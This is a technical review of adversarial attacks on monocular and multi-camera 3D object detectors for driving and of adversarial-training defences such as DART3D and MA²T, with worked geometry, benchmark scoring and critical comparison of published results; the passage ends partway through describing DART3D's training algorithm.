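# Adversarial training for camera-based 3D perception: uncertainty-aware and depth-aware defences and their cost in clean accuracy

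## How a camera-based detector infers depth, and how small image changes mislead it

Monocular 3D detection predicts the 3D position, size and heading of objects from a single camera image. It is used mainly in driving, where the objects are mostly cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Its main attraction is that a camera costs much less than a LiDAR, the laser scanner that measures distance directly. A camera image contains no distance measurements, and a small car nearby can cover the same pixels as a larger one farther away. The detector therefore has to infer depth from what it learned in training about how cars look at different distances.

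Adversarial examples can mislead this inference. These are inputs deliberately changed, within a stated limit, to make a model err, and in a photograph the change can be too faint for a person to notice. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate such examples throughout training and teach the detector to answer correctly on them. *AdvMono3D* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a version for monocular detectors called DART3D, which adds a denoiser that runs on randomly selected images. The paper reports higher accuracy under attack than with plain adversarial training. Few other studies have tested defences for this kind of detector, so part of the evidence has to come from two related tasks, depth estimation for whole images and detection with several cameras.

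### One pixel, one and a half metres

In the pinhole model of a camera, an object of height $H$ at distance $z$ covers $h = fH/z$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. Solving for distance gives the relation on which many monocular detectors rest:

$$z = \frac{fH}{h}$$

*Delving into Localization Errors for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives the mean height of cars in the KITTI driving dataset as 1.53 m. With a focal length of 721 pixels, a car of that height spans 721 × 1.53 / 40, or about 27.6 pixels, at 40 m. If a detector measures 26.6 pixels instead, it places the car at 41.5 m, and if it measures 28.6 pixels, it places the car at 38.6 m. An error of one pixel therefore shifts the estimated distance by about 1.5 m. This shift grows with the square of the distance, because the derivative of distance $z$ with respect to pixel height $h$ has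 magnitude $z^2/(fH)$, where $f$ is the focal length and $H$ is the car's real height. The same one-pixel error shifts the estimate by 0.36 m at 20 m and by 3.3 m at 60 m.

An error in the car's estimated real height also changes the estimated depth in proportion. *GUPNet++* (2023), a detector built around this formula, had a mean error of 0.083 m in the real height of cars on KITTI's validation images, which is enough to shift a car at 40 m by about 2 m. Its mean error in the height of the 2D box was 3.1 pixels. That average includes near cars, whose boxes are so tall that a few pixels matter little, but the same error would make the estimated depth of a distant car badly wrong.

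Whether 1.5 m matters depends on how strictly the benchmark scores position, and KITTI is strict. It counts a predicted car as correct only if the predicted and true boxes have an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.7, meaning the volume they share divided by the volume they cover together. Suppose that size, heading and everything else are right and the box has only slipped by $\Delta$ along the car's length $l$. Then

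$$\text{IoU} = \frac{l - \Delta}{l + \Delta}$$

and the threshold of 0.7 allows a slip of 0.176 times the length. That is 0.69 m for a car 3.9 m long, or 0.62 m for the mean length of 3.53 m with which Ma and colleagues work. Half a pixel uses up this tolerance at 40 m, and a full pixel does so from about 28 m outward. This is also the lenient case, a car pointing along the line of sight. When a car crosses the view, an error in depth slides the box across its width instead, and for the mean width of 1.63 m the tolerance is a mere 0.29 m.

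Real detectors do not apply the formula bare. The height of the 2D box belongs to the nearest part of the car, so it yields the depth of the nearest corner and not of the centre. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Geometric Depth in Monocular 3D Object Detection*, derive the gap from the length $L$, the width $W$ and the yaw angle $\gamma$, and add it back:

$$z = \frac{fH}{h} + \frac{L}{2}|\sin\gamma| + \frac{W}{2}|\cos\gamma|$$

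For a mean-sized car seen from straight behind, the correction is half the car's length, 1.77 m, almost three times what the threshold allows. (The paper calls this case "sideways", but a car whose length lies along the optical axis is seen end-on.) *GUPNet++* handles the same gap with a learned bias term.

Published results differ on how much an uncorrected formula reduces accuracy in practice. *MonoDGP* (2024) reports an average precision of 7.99 on KITTI's moderate validation objects when depth is computed from the box height alone, and 20.73 when it is computed from the height projected from the object's centre. Zhang and colleagues report 24.73 and 24.18 for what look like the same two choices, in the opposite order. The difference may arise because a network trained end to end can learn to output a "height" that makes the formula give the correct depth.

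### Why depth is the weakest estimate

Researchers can find a detector's weak part by replacing one of its predictions with the true value and measuring how much the score rises. Ma and colleagues did this in 2021 with a baseline that scored 11.12 on KITTI's moderate validation cars. True 3D sizes raised the score only to 11.96 and true headings only to 11.88, but true depth raised it to 38.01. The true position of the object's centre in the image raised it to 23.90 according to their table, though their text gives 18.97. Depth and centre together raised it to 78.84.

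In *Learning Geometry-Guided Depth via Projective Modeling for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2021), true depth alone raised a similar baseline from 11.84 to 70.91. The size of the gain evidently depends on how well the detector performs otherwise, above all on how well it finds the projected centre, but the ranking does not change. *Are we Missing Confidence in Pseudo-LiDAR Methods for Monocular 3D Object Detection?* (2020) had already reported the same ranking for two other detectors. In *RefineAny3D*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the test on Cube R-CNN, a detector for indoor and outdoor scenes trained on much broader data. True depth raised its score from 36.00 to 65.92, while true size or heading changed it by less than 0.3. When they instead used depth from MoGe-2, a large general-purpose depth model, and corrected from the visible surface to the object's centre, the score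 fell below the original 36.00 to 32.32, which shows that a model that produces good depth maps for whole scenes is not necessarily precise enough for a single car.

The errors follow the pattern that the geometry predicts. *SMOKE* (2020), an early single-stage detector, had a depth error that grew with distance, and *Boosting Monocular 3D Object Detection with Object-Centric Auxiliary Depth Supervision* (2022) found that most of a monocular detector's location error lies along the line from the camera to the object. The same paper reports that a plainly visible car often gets a high confidence score even when its estimated distance is badly wrong. An attacker who shifts only the estimated depth may therefore leave a confident detection in the wrong place.

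### The parts of a detector

Ma and colleagues' detector, MonoDLE, has a typical layout. A backbone network turns the image into a map of features, and seven small networks, called heads, each predict one type of output from that map.

The 2D heads produce a heatmap showing where objects are and their class, a fine correction to each object's 2D centre, and the width and height of its 2D box. Four other heads predict the offset to the point where the centre of the 3D box projects into the image, the 3D size in metres, the heading, and the depth. The heading is first assigned to one of 12 angular bins and then refined. The detector places the object at the predicted depth along the ray through the projected centre, so an error in depth also shifts the object's sideways position.

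The detector inside DART3D follows the same plan, except that it first cuts out the features of each 2D detection and then estimates the 3D quantities from them. Li and colleagues sort its training losses into a 2D group, a 3D group (offset, size and heading) and a depth loss. An attacker can try to increase the losses in any of these groups, and IDP, the attack on which DART3D trains, targets the three in turn. In MonoDLE, *GUPNet++* and DART3D, the depth branch outputs a spread along with each depth and learns that spread through its loss.

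Bird's-eye-view (BEV) detectors convert images from one or more cameras into a top-down map of features and detect objects on that map. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) divides them by how they get from image to map. BEVDet and BEVDepth explicitly estimate a depth for each pixel and use it to project the image features into 3D space; BEVDepth also trains this estimate against LiDAR points. DETR3D, PETR and BEVFormer have no explicit depth step. They start from candidate objects or map positions in 3D and gather the relevant image features. They must still infer distance from the images, but they have one fewer intermediate quantity that an attacker could corrupt.

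### How KITTI and nuScenes keep score

KITTI is the standard benchmark for monocular detection. It has 7,481 training images and 7,518 test images whose labels its organisers withhold, so most studies split the training images into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation. The score is average precision (AP). Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, recall the share of true objects that the detector finds, and AP (R40) averages the best precision $p$ attainable at 40 levels of recall:

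$$\text{AP}_{R40} = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{r \in \{1/40,\,2/40,\dots,1\}} \max_{r' \ge r} p(r')$$

The benchmark reports it in percent for easy, moderate and hard objects, and researchers usually rank methods by the moderate figure. A detection must reach an IoU of 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. Monocular detectors score low. On moderate cars in the test set, MonoDLE reached 12.26 in 2021, and MonoPCA, Zhang and colleagues' 2026 detector that uses the corrected depth formula, reached 20.55. A difference of three or four points is therefore about a fifth of the whole score.

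The nuScenes dataset has 1,000 driving scenes recorded with six cameras around the vehicle, and labels for ten kinds of object. It matches predictions to objects by the distance between their centres on the ground and not by overlap, and its mean average precision (mAP) averages over classes and over thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. The 1.5 m error of the worked example, fatal on KITTI, still counts as a hit at the two looser thresholds. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) combines mAP with five average errors $E_k$ on the matched objects, in position, size, heading, velocity and attributes such as "parked":

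$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(1 - \min(1, E_k)\big)\Big]$$

Both mAP and NDS run from 0 to 1.

### Attacks and their limits

An attacker can shift a height estimate by half a pixel through small changes to many pixel values. The detector's loss is a differentiable function of every pixel value, so the backpropagation used to train the weights can also compute the gradient with respect to the image. For a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$, the loss rises by roughly the inner product of $\delta$ and that gradient. If no value may move by more than $\epsilon$, the attacker raises the loss most, to first order, by moving every value by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. Each change has only a small effect on the loss, but these effects add up over the almost 1.5 million values in a colour image at 1280 × 384, the resolution Li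 and colleagues use.

The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the change. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, it caps the change to each value. Under the $L_2$ norm, it caps the square root of the summed squared changes, which lets an attacker make large changes to a few pixels. For adversarial training, Li and colleagues set $\epsilon = 3$ on pixel values from 0 to 255, or about 1% of that range.

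Three attacks recur in this literature, all of which follow the sign of the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published in 2014, takes one step of full size:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x, y)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $y$ the true labels. Projected gradient descent (PGD), from Madry and colleagues in 2017, takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$, usually from a random starting point near $x$, and after each one clips the result back into the permitted range, an operation written $\Pi_\epsilon$:

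$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_t, y))\big)$$

The momentum iterative method (MI-FGSM), from Dong and colleagues in 2018, keeps a running sum $g$ of past gradients, each scaled to unit $L_1$ norm, and steps along the sign of the sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

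The factor $\mu$ sets how much of the gradient from earlier steps to keep. Momentum steadies the update direction, and its main purpose was to produce images that mislead other models more often.

The detector Probabilistic and Geometric Depth has the same initials as the attack projected gradient descent. In this report, PGD-Det refers to the detector and PGD to the attack.

All three methods need the gradient, so in their plain form they are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model and its weights. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and typically builds the adversarial example on another model, hoping it will also fool the target. Attacks also differ in what they alter. A pixel perturbation changes the whole image slightly, which in a moving car would mean tampering with the camera's output in real time. A patch is a conspicuous printed pattern that covers part of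 the object; its area is limited, but its pixels can differ from the original by any amount. Camouflage covers the whole body of a vehicle with a pattern, so that it works from many angles. Patches and camouflage are the more practical threat on a road, though most adversarial training deals with pixel perturbations.

### What the attacks do to undefended detectors

Li and colleagues attacked four monocular detectors that had had no adversarial training. These are their 2023 figures for moderate cars on KITTI, in AP (R40):

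| Detector | Clean | FGSM | PGD | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUPNet | 16.44 | 5.49 | 2.23 | 2.40 |
| MonoDLE | 12.26 | 4.54 | 2.05 | 2.10 |
| MonoDDE | 16.31 | 5.76 | 2.40 | 3.14 |
| DID-M3D | 17.11 | 6.19 | 3.05 | 2.43 |

One gradient step cuts the score by about two thirds, and several steps cut it to 14 to 18% of its original value. Adding momentum does not consistently strengthen the attack, as MI-FGSM did less harm than PGD to three of the four detectors. This is unsurprising when the attacker already has the exact gradient.

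The clean and attacked scores for MonoDLE may come from different images. Its clean scores (17.231 easy, 12.262 moderate, 10.299 hard) almost exactly match those that Ma and colleagues published for KITTI's test set, whose labels are secret. On the validation set, they reported 13.66 for moderate cars. The gap between the test and validation scores is trivial compared with a drop to 2 points, but it is as large as some of the differences between defences.

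Multi-camera detectors do little better. Xie and colleagues attacked a range of models on nuScenes with patches and with PGD under an $L_\infty$ budget of 5. They used a step size of 0.1 and between 1 and 50 steps, so only 50-step runs could change a pixel by the full 5, and the averages below include many weaker attacks. The attacked NDS is the mean over pixel and patch attacks. The last two columns separate pixel attacks that aim to change the predicted class from those that aim to change location, heading and velocity.

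| Detector | Depth step | Clean NDS | Attacked NDS | mAP, class attack | mAP, location attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | monocular | 0.395 | 0.134 | 0.086 | 0.052 |
| PGD-Det | monocular | 0.409 | 0.144 | 0.095 | 0.069 |
| BEVDet (ResNet-101) | BEV, explicit | 0.386 | 0.127 | 0.056 | 0.106 |
| BEVDepth (ResNet-101) | BEV, explicit | 0.417 | 0.153 | 0.073 | 0.146 |
| DETR3D | BEV, none | 0.422 | 0.176 | 0.080 | 0.145 |

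The clean scores come from the full validation set and the attacked scores from a small subset, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain. An attacked NDS near 0.15 is also worse than it looks. When Xie and colleagues attacked DETR3D with AutoPGD, a stronger variant of PGD, its mAP dropped to 0.052 and its NDS to 0.137. By the formula above, mAP contributes only 0.026 of that NDS. The rest comes from how accurately the detector estimated the size, attributes and position of the few objects it still matched.

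The result also depends on how much of the input an attacker controls. BEVDepth4D, which combines the current frame with an earlier one, kept an NDS of 0.214 under attack, the best in the study, but Xie and colleagues had altered only the current frame. When they attacked every frame that BEVFormer-Base received, the version that uses earlier frames scored 0.145, lower than the 0.159 of the version that uses only the current frame.

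Patches also worked as black-box attacks, against models they were not optimised on. A single patch optimised on FCOS3D and pasted onto objects in unseen scenes cut PETR's mAP by more than 70% relative to a random pattern of the same size. Patches optimised on the two monocular detectors transferred to other models more readily than those optimised on BEVDet and BEVDepth.

Attacks on location did more harm than attacks on class to the two monocular detectors that Xie and colleagues tested, although they conclude that class attacks do more harm overall. FCOS3D kept an mAP of 0.086 under the class attack and 0.052 under the location attack, while BEVDet, BEVDepth and DETR3D were all harmed less by the location attack. Two detectors are weak evidence, and the location loss in these tests also includes heading and velocity, but the geometry would suggest this result for a detector that has to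 infer distance from a single view.

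## Standard adversarial training for a detector with several losses

Adversarial training uses such attacks during training. In its standard form, it changes only the training images, not the detector's architecture or loss function.

### The min-max objective and the training loop

Ordinary training searches for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss over the training data small. Adversarial training minimises the average of the highest loss that a permitted perturbation can cause on each image:

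$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the detector, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data, and the other symbols mean the same as in the attacks above. The objective comes from image classification, and *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) states it in the same form for object detectors.

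If developers could solve the inner maximisation exactly, a low maximum would guarantee that no perturbation within the budget causes a high loss on the training images. This is infeasible for a deep network, so they approximate the maximum with a few steps of PGD or a similar attack. The trained detector then resists the kind of perturbation that those steps find but may still fail on others.

One update of the weights goes as follows:

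1. Take a batch of images with their labels, and add a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Run the detector on the perturbed images, compute the loss, and backpropagate it to the pixel values.
3. Change the pixel values by one PGD step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has made $K$ moves.
5. Run the detector on the result, compute the loss against the original labels, backpropagate it to the weights, and update them.

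The labels stay the same because a change of three grey levels does not move the car. The perturbations must be recomputed at every update because the weights have changed and the old perturbations may no longer be very effective.

Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole network, so an update with $K$ attack steps takes about $K+1$ such pairs of passes, where ordinary training takes one. Li and colleagues' settings for DART3D use three attack steps, which makes about four pairs per update. Their 140 epochs therefore take about as much computation as 560 ordinary ones, or a little less, because the attack steps can skip the gradients for the weights. An attack of 20 steps would need about 21 pairs per update.

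"Free" adversarial training (Shafahi et al., 2019) takes less computation than full PGD training because it gets the gradients for both the pixels and the weights from a single backward pass. It replays each batch several times, updating the perturbation and the weights together on every replay. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, trained 2D detectors this way with four replays per batch. They report robustness comparable to that of full PGD training, which took 20 times as long.

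### One perturbation for several losses

An image classifier has one loss, but a monocular 3D detector is trained on the sum of at least the three groups of losses described above, for the 2D box, the 3D attributes and the depth. The attacker has only one image to perturb, so each pixel value can move in only one direction, and the direction that increases one loss may decrease another.

Suppose raising a certain pixel value by one grey level raises the 2D loss by 0.9, lowers the 3D loss by 0.2 and lowers the depth loss by 0.3. The gradient of the sum is +0.4, so an attack on the summed loss raises the pixel value, which slightly improves the 3D and depth estimates. If the 2D gradients are larger across much of the image, the attack mostly degrades the 2D box. Training on such images exposes the detector to little corruption of its depth estimate, which is already its weakest.

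Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, were the first to study this conflict in training a detector. They used SSD, a 2D detector with one loss for an object's class and one for the location of its box. An attack on either loss damaged both outputs, which makes sense because both heads use the same backbone features. But a pixel-by-pixel comparison showed that the two losses' gradients differed in size and only partly agreed in direction.

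Their remedy keeps the losses apart while the program builds the perturbation. From the same random start, it takes one full-sized FGSM step on the classification loss and, separately, one on the localisation loss. It then computes the summed loss on both resulting images and trains on whichever scores higher. The sum only picks the winner, so the two gradients never cancel each other within one image. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, with a budget of 8, they reported these scores in 2019 (mAP in percent, counting a box as correct from an overlap of 0.5):

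| Loss attacked in training | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Sum of both | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| Classification only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| Localisation only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| Whichever attack does more harm | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

Choosing between the two attacks beat attacking the sum of the losses by 10.8 points under the classification attack and by 4.7 under the localisation attack. Surprisingly, training on classification attacks protected the boxes against localisation attacks better than training on localisation attacks did (32.2 versus 26.5). Attacking an output's own loss during training may therefore not be the best way to protect that output, and the same could be true of depth.

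Two 2021 papers built on this. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* also found that attacking the total loss worked no better than attacking the classification loss alone, and sometimes worse, so it adopted the same selection rule. *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection* went back to one combined loss but capped each task's share so that no single task could dominate the attack. It also balanced the classes, since an image with ten cars and one cyclist otherwise yields a perturbation aimed almost entirely at the cars.

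Most of this advantage disappeared in later tests. Li, Chen and Hu (2025) pointed out that the earlier evaluations had used PGD with a step as large as the whole budget, which can do little more than move each pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. They used 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, which was the strongest step size they tried. Against this attack on the classification loss, an SSD trained on the plain summed loss scored 20.7, one trained by Zhang and Wang's rule 19.6, and one trained by the class-aware method 21.0. The corresponding scores for Faster R-CNN, a more accurate detector, were 19.0, 18.2 and 19.1. The order differs from that of 2019, and the gaps are too small to mean much.

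RobustDet, the detector proposed in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022), fared far worse. It uses a small network to classify images as clean or adversarial and selects its convolution weights accordingly. The paper reported a score of 41.5 under the classification attack. Li, Chen and Hu tested the released model at the same budget, changing only the step size, and got 0.7, below the 1.3 of an undefended SSD. According to them, the small network recognised only large perturbations and missed attacks made in several small steps. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still ranks RobustDet above both Zhang and Wang's method and the class-aware one, on clean and on attacked images.

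Starting from an adversarially trained backbone helped far more than any choice of loss. When Li, Chen and Hu used a backbone already trained this way on ImageNet, a large classification dataset, the score of the Faster R-CNN trained on the plain summed loss rose from 19.0 to 32.2 under the classification attack. Lébé and colleagues rebuilt Zhang and Wang's method in 2026 and removed batch normalisation, a layer that rescales features by their statistics over the batch. This raised the score under a classification attack from 7.5 to 16.8 and improved the clean score as well. Zhang and Wang had kept that layer, so part of what they measured in 2019 may have come from how it interacts with each kind of attack.

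Lébé and colleagues' own detector uses no adversarial examples. They constrain most of its layers so that a small change in the input can cause only a limited change in the output, a property known as a Lipschitz bound. A looser version of this detector, combined with Zhang and Wang's training, did slightly worse than that training alone on the two attacks used in training (13.2 against 16.8 for classification, 31.9 against 33.3 for localisation). It did better by 1.6 to 15.3 points on the four attacks not used to train either detector.

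They also tested the constrained detectors on KITTI without any adversarial training. Under an attack on localisation, the strictest version reached an mAP of 70.4 in 2D detection, against 27.5 for the ordinary SSD. On clean images, the scores were 76.8 and 79.8. Training took about twice as long as usual, which is half as long as adversarial training with a three-step attack. However, the attack budget was small, with an $L_2$ norm of 1 for images of 1024 × 1024 with values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, that is about 0.14 grey levels per value. A perturbation that uses the full $L_\infty$ budget of 3 grey levels everywhere on such an image has an $L_2$ norm of about 21. They also left the head that predicts the boxes unconstrained, because it is an open question how well constrained networks can do regression, which depth estimation also requires.

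In 2D detectors, the gradients of the different losses conflict, but no way of handling this has shown a clear benefit under a well-tuned attack. The conflict could matter more in a 3D detector, because it has a third loss and a small error in the quantity that loss trains is enough to miss the object.

### IDP attacks one loss at a time

IDP, short for Iterative Deterioration of Perception, is the attack that Li and colleagues designed for this case. They start from the summed objective

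$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \ell_{2d}(x+\delta) + \ell_{3d}(x+\delta) + \ell_{depth}(x+\delta)$$

but their algorithm never computes the gradient of this sum. It starts from random noise and takes the losses in turn, the 2D loss in the first step, the 3D loss in the second and the depth loss in the third, and then begins again:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(\delta_t + \beta \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\, \ell_{k(t)}(x+\delta_t)\big)\Big), \qquad k = 2d,\ 3d,\ depth,\ 2d,\ \dots$$

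The step size is $\beta$, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips the perturbation to the budget, as in PGD. Li and colleagues chose the order because a detector of this type learns the 2D quantities first, uses them for the 3D attributes, and combines both to estimate depth. They describe IDP as based on MI-FGSM, but the algorithm has no momentum term, so it is PGD that cycles through the losses.

The rotation changes which losses determine the direction of the attack. The sign function discards the size of a gradient, so each loss moves every pixel value by the same amount on its turn. In the example with gradients of 0.9, −0.2 and −0.3, the large 2D gradient determined the direction of the summed attack. Under IDP, it moves the pixel value one step up, and the two small gradients each move it one step down.

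The effect of the projection is easiest to see on a single pixel value with a budget of 3, a step size of 2 and three steps from zero. Assume that the sign of each loss's gradient stays fixed throughout:

| Signs (2D, 3D, depth) | After the 2D step | After the 3D step | After the depth step |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, +, + | 2 | 3 (clipped from 4) | 3 (clipped from 5) |
| +, −, + | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| +, +, − | 2 | 3 (clipped from 4) | 1 |

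In the last two rows, two losses push the value up and one pushes it down, so both rows would end at 2 without clipping. In the bottom row, clipping removes one level before the depth step. Because the depth step comes last, an opposing depth gradient lowers the final value more than an opposing 3D gradient does. A three-step attack on the summed loss would end at 3 in every row if the gradient's sign stayed positive. IDP uses the full budget only on pixels where all three losses agree, and less where they conflict. In a real run, the signs can change after every step and the random start shifts the path, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and do not predict actual pixel values.

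The paper gives these settings (budget 3, step size 2, three steps) for adversarial training in general, not specifically for IDP or for the attacks in its tests. If they apply to IDP, each image receives exactly one step per loss, including the depth loss. The step is also large, at two thirds of the budget, whereas Li, Chen and Hu found a step of a quarter of the budget to be strongest for 2D detectors.

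In the 2023 tests on the four undefended detectors, IDP did more harm than FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM, and it left the lowest score for every detector at all three levels of difficulty. On moderate cars, it cut GUPNet's AP (R40) to 1.04, where PGD had left 2.23. The table sets IDP beside the strongest of the three older attacks on each detector:

| Detector | Clean, moderate | Strongest older attack, moderate | IDP, easy | IDP, moderate | IDP, hard |
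|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUPNet | 16.44 | 2.23 (PGD) | 2.12 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| MonoDLE | 12.26 | 2.05 (PGD) | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| MonoDDE | 16.31 | 2.40 (PGD) | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| DID-M3D | 17.11 | 2.43 (MI-FGSM) | 2.08 | 1.37 | 1.28 |

IDP looks much stronger than the best older attack in relative terms, since it leaves only about a third to a half as much AP, but the absolute gap is 1.1 to 1.7 points, at the bottom of the scale. One of the 40 recall levels in AP (R40) is worth 2.5 points at perfect precision, so the difference between PGD and IDP on GUPNet is less than half of one level. Under IDP, MonoDDE scores higher on hard cars than on moderate ones, which suggests that figures this small are partly noise. The paper reports no spread over repeated runs.

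The comparison also does not explain why IDP outperforms PGD. Li and colleagues do not state which loss their PGD attack raised, or whether it took as many steps as IDP. A PGD attack on the depth loss alone, with the same number of steps, would have shown whether the rotation matters or whether any attack that reaches the depth branch does as well. IDP is at least strong enough to be suitable for adversarial training, but this does not show that training on it produces more robust detectors.

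### Perturbing several modules of a driving system

An end-to-end driving system has the same difficulty on a larger scale. It is a single network that turns camera images into a planned path, and each of its modules has its own loss. UniAD, for example, has modules that track objects, map the road, forecast motion, predict which space will be occupied and plan the car's route. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents MA²T, a method that adapts adversarial training to UniAD and to VAD, a system that represents the scene as vectors.

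MA²T differs from standard adversarial training in two ways, the more important being that it perturbs the links between modules as well as the camera images. In UniAD, it perturbs four of these links, such as the features passed from tracking to motion forecasting, so the later modules learn directly to work with corrupted inputs. It chooses all five perturbations to increase the sum of all the modules' losses. Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing each perturbation to increase its own module's loss, and choosing all of them to increase only the planning loss, but both variants protected the planner less well. This result conflicts with the 2019 approach and supports the later finding that the plain sum is good enough.

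The other addition is a set of weights that MA²T recalculates every 100 batches. For each module $j$ out of $N$, it compares the last two values of the loss and converts the ratio into a weight:

$$R_j = \frac{\mathcal{L}_j^{t-1}}{\mathcal{L}_j^{t-2}}, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{N\, e^{(R_j-\bar{R})/\sigma_R}}{\sum_k e^{(R_k-\bar{R})/\sigma_R}}, \qquad W_j^{t+1} = 0.2\,W_j^{t} + 0.8\,\alpha_j$$

Here $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratios. A module whose loss falls slowly has a high ratio and gets more weight, so that all the modules train at similar rates.

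It is hard to tell how much the reweighting did in practice. The paper's algorithm listing inverts the ratio, which would favour the modules that improve fastest. The reported weights hardly moved (1.023 for planning and 0.981 for mapping), although dividing by the standard deviation forces the largest $\alpha$ to be at least about six times the smallest at every update. The reported weights may be averages over many updates. Without the reweighting, the planning error rose from 1.23 to 1.31 m, but the main results give 1.72 m for the full method under what appears to be the same attack.

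One epoch of adversarial training for UniAD takes a day on eight A800 GPUs, and UniAD's ordinary training runs for 20 epochs. Zhang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the trained model for three epochs, with five attack steps per update. Two more epochs reduced the error under attack only from 1.72 to 1.68 m.

They measured the average distance between the planned and the true path over the next three seconds on nuScenes. For comparison they trained the same systems on images perturbed by FGSM and by PGD under three different norms. The table gives the lowest error among these four baselines for each attack, in metres:

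| Attack | UniAD, undefended | UniAD, best baseline | UniAD, MA²T | VAD, undefended | VAD, best baseline | VAD, MA²T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 1.08 | 1.38 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.14 | 1.08 |
| FGSM | 2.18 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 1.30 | 0.94 |
| MI-FGSM | 2.47 | 2.06 | 1.70 | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| PGD, $L_1$ | 1.56 | 1.60 | 1.55 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.09 |
| PGD, $L_2$ | 1.62 | 1.63 | 1.52 | 1.24 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
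| PGD, $L_\infty$ | 2.43 | 1.99 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 2.15 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.42 | 1.24 |

On UniAD, MA²T reduced the error substantially against the stronger attacks. Under AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, it cut the error by 0.77 m compared with no defence and by 0.37 m compared with the best baseline. It also lost less performance on clean images than the baselines. Under FGSM, however, all four baselines had a lower error, which contradicts the claim that MA²T consistently outperforms the other methods.

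The comparison also favours MA²T because Zhang and colleagues chose its budgets by measuring the error under PGD with the $L_\infty$ norm, which is one of the test attacks. The result depends heavily on these budgets. The best image budget in training was 0.8, four times the 0.2 used in the test. Halving it raised the error from 1.72 to 2.08 m, which is worse than the best baseline.

The figures for VAD are harder to believe. The baseline defences left it with more planning error than no defence under every attack but one. MA²T reduced the undefended system's error by at most 0.11 m under attack and added 0.35 m on clean images. After MA²T, VAD's planning error was also lower under FGSM (0.94 m) and $L_\infty$ PGD (0.89 m) than on clean images (1.08 m), although an effective attack should increase it. Either the clean figure is wrong or the attacks raised other losses without making planning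 worse. The paper's text reports a gain of 0.58 m for VAD, but no difference in these results exceeds 0.44 m.

Zhang and colleagues went further than most in attacking their own defence. They built three attacks that perturb the links between modules, as the training does, and the most damaging one aimed every perturbation at the planning loss. MA²T reduced UniAD's error under that attack by 3.49 m, or 58%, which implies a remaining error of about 2.5 m, roughly twice the clean error. An attacker who can only alter the camera images could not perturb those links, so this test is harsher than the threat on the road.

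They also tested the systems driving in the CARLA simulator, with the same noise pattern added to every image. UniAD's driving score fell from 39.42 to 37.91 under attack, and MA²T brought it back to 38.86. VAD's score fell further, from 37.72 to 25.64. Its score with MA²T is 35.39 in the results table, a recovery of four fifths of the loss, but 26.87 in the text, a recovery of one tenth.

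## Residual learning with a denoiser that is switched on at random

DART3D trains on images perturbed by IDP and adds two things to standard adversarial training. One is a denoiser, placed before the detector, that estimates the perturbation in an image and subtracts it. The other is a random draw that decides whether a training image passes through the denoiser or goes straight to the detector. Li and colleagues call the denoising "residual learning" because the network learns the difference between the perturbed and clean images (the residual) rather than reconstructing the whole image.

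### The training algorithm

Let $x$ be the clean image, $\delta$ the perturbation, and $R$ the denoiser's estimate of what to remove. One update then runs as follows:

1. IDP computes $\delta$ from the true labels and the current weights, which gives the perturbed image $x+\delta$.
2. The program subtracts the same perturbation from the clean image to form a target, $x-\delta$.
3. It draws a random number and compares it with a fixed threshold $r$.
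4. On one side of the threshold, the perturbed image passes through the denoiser and the detector trains on the output. A residual loss pulls that output towards the target.
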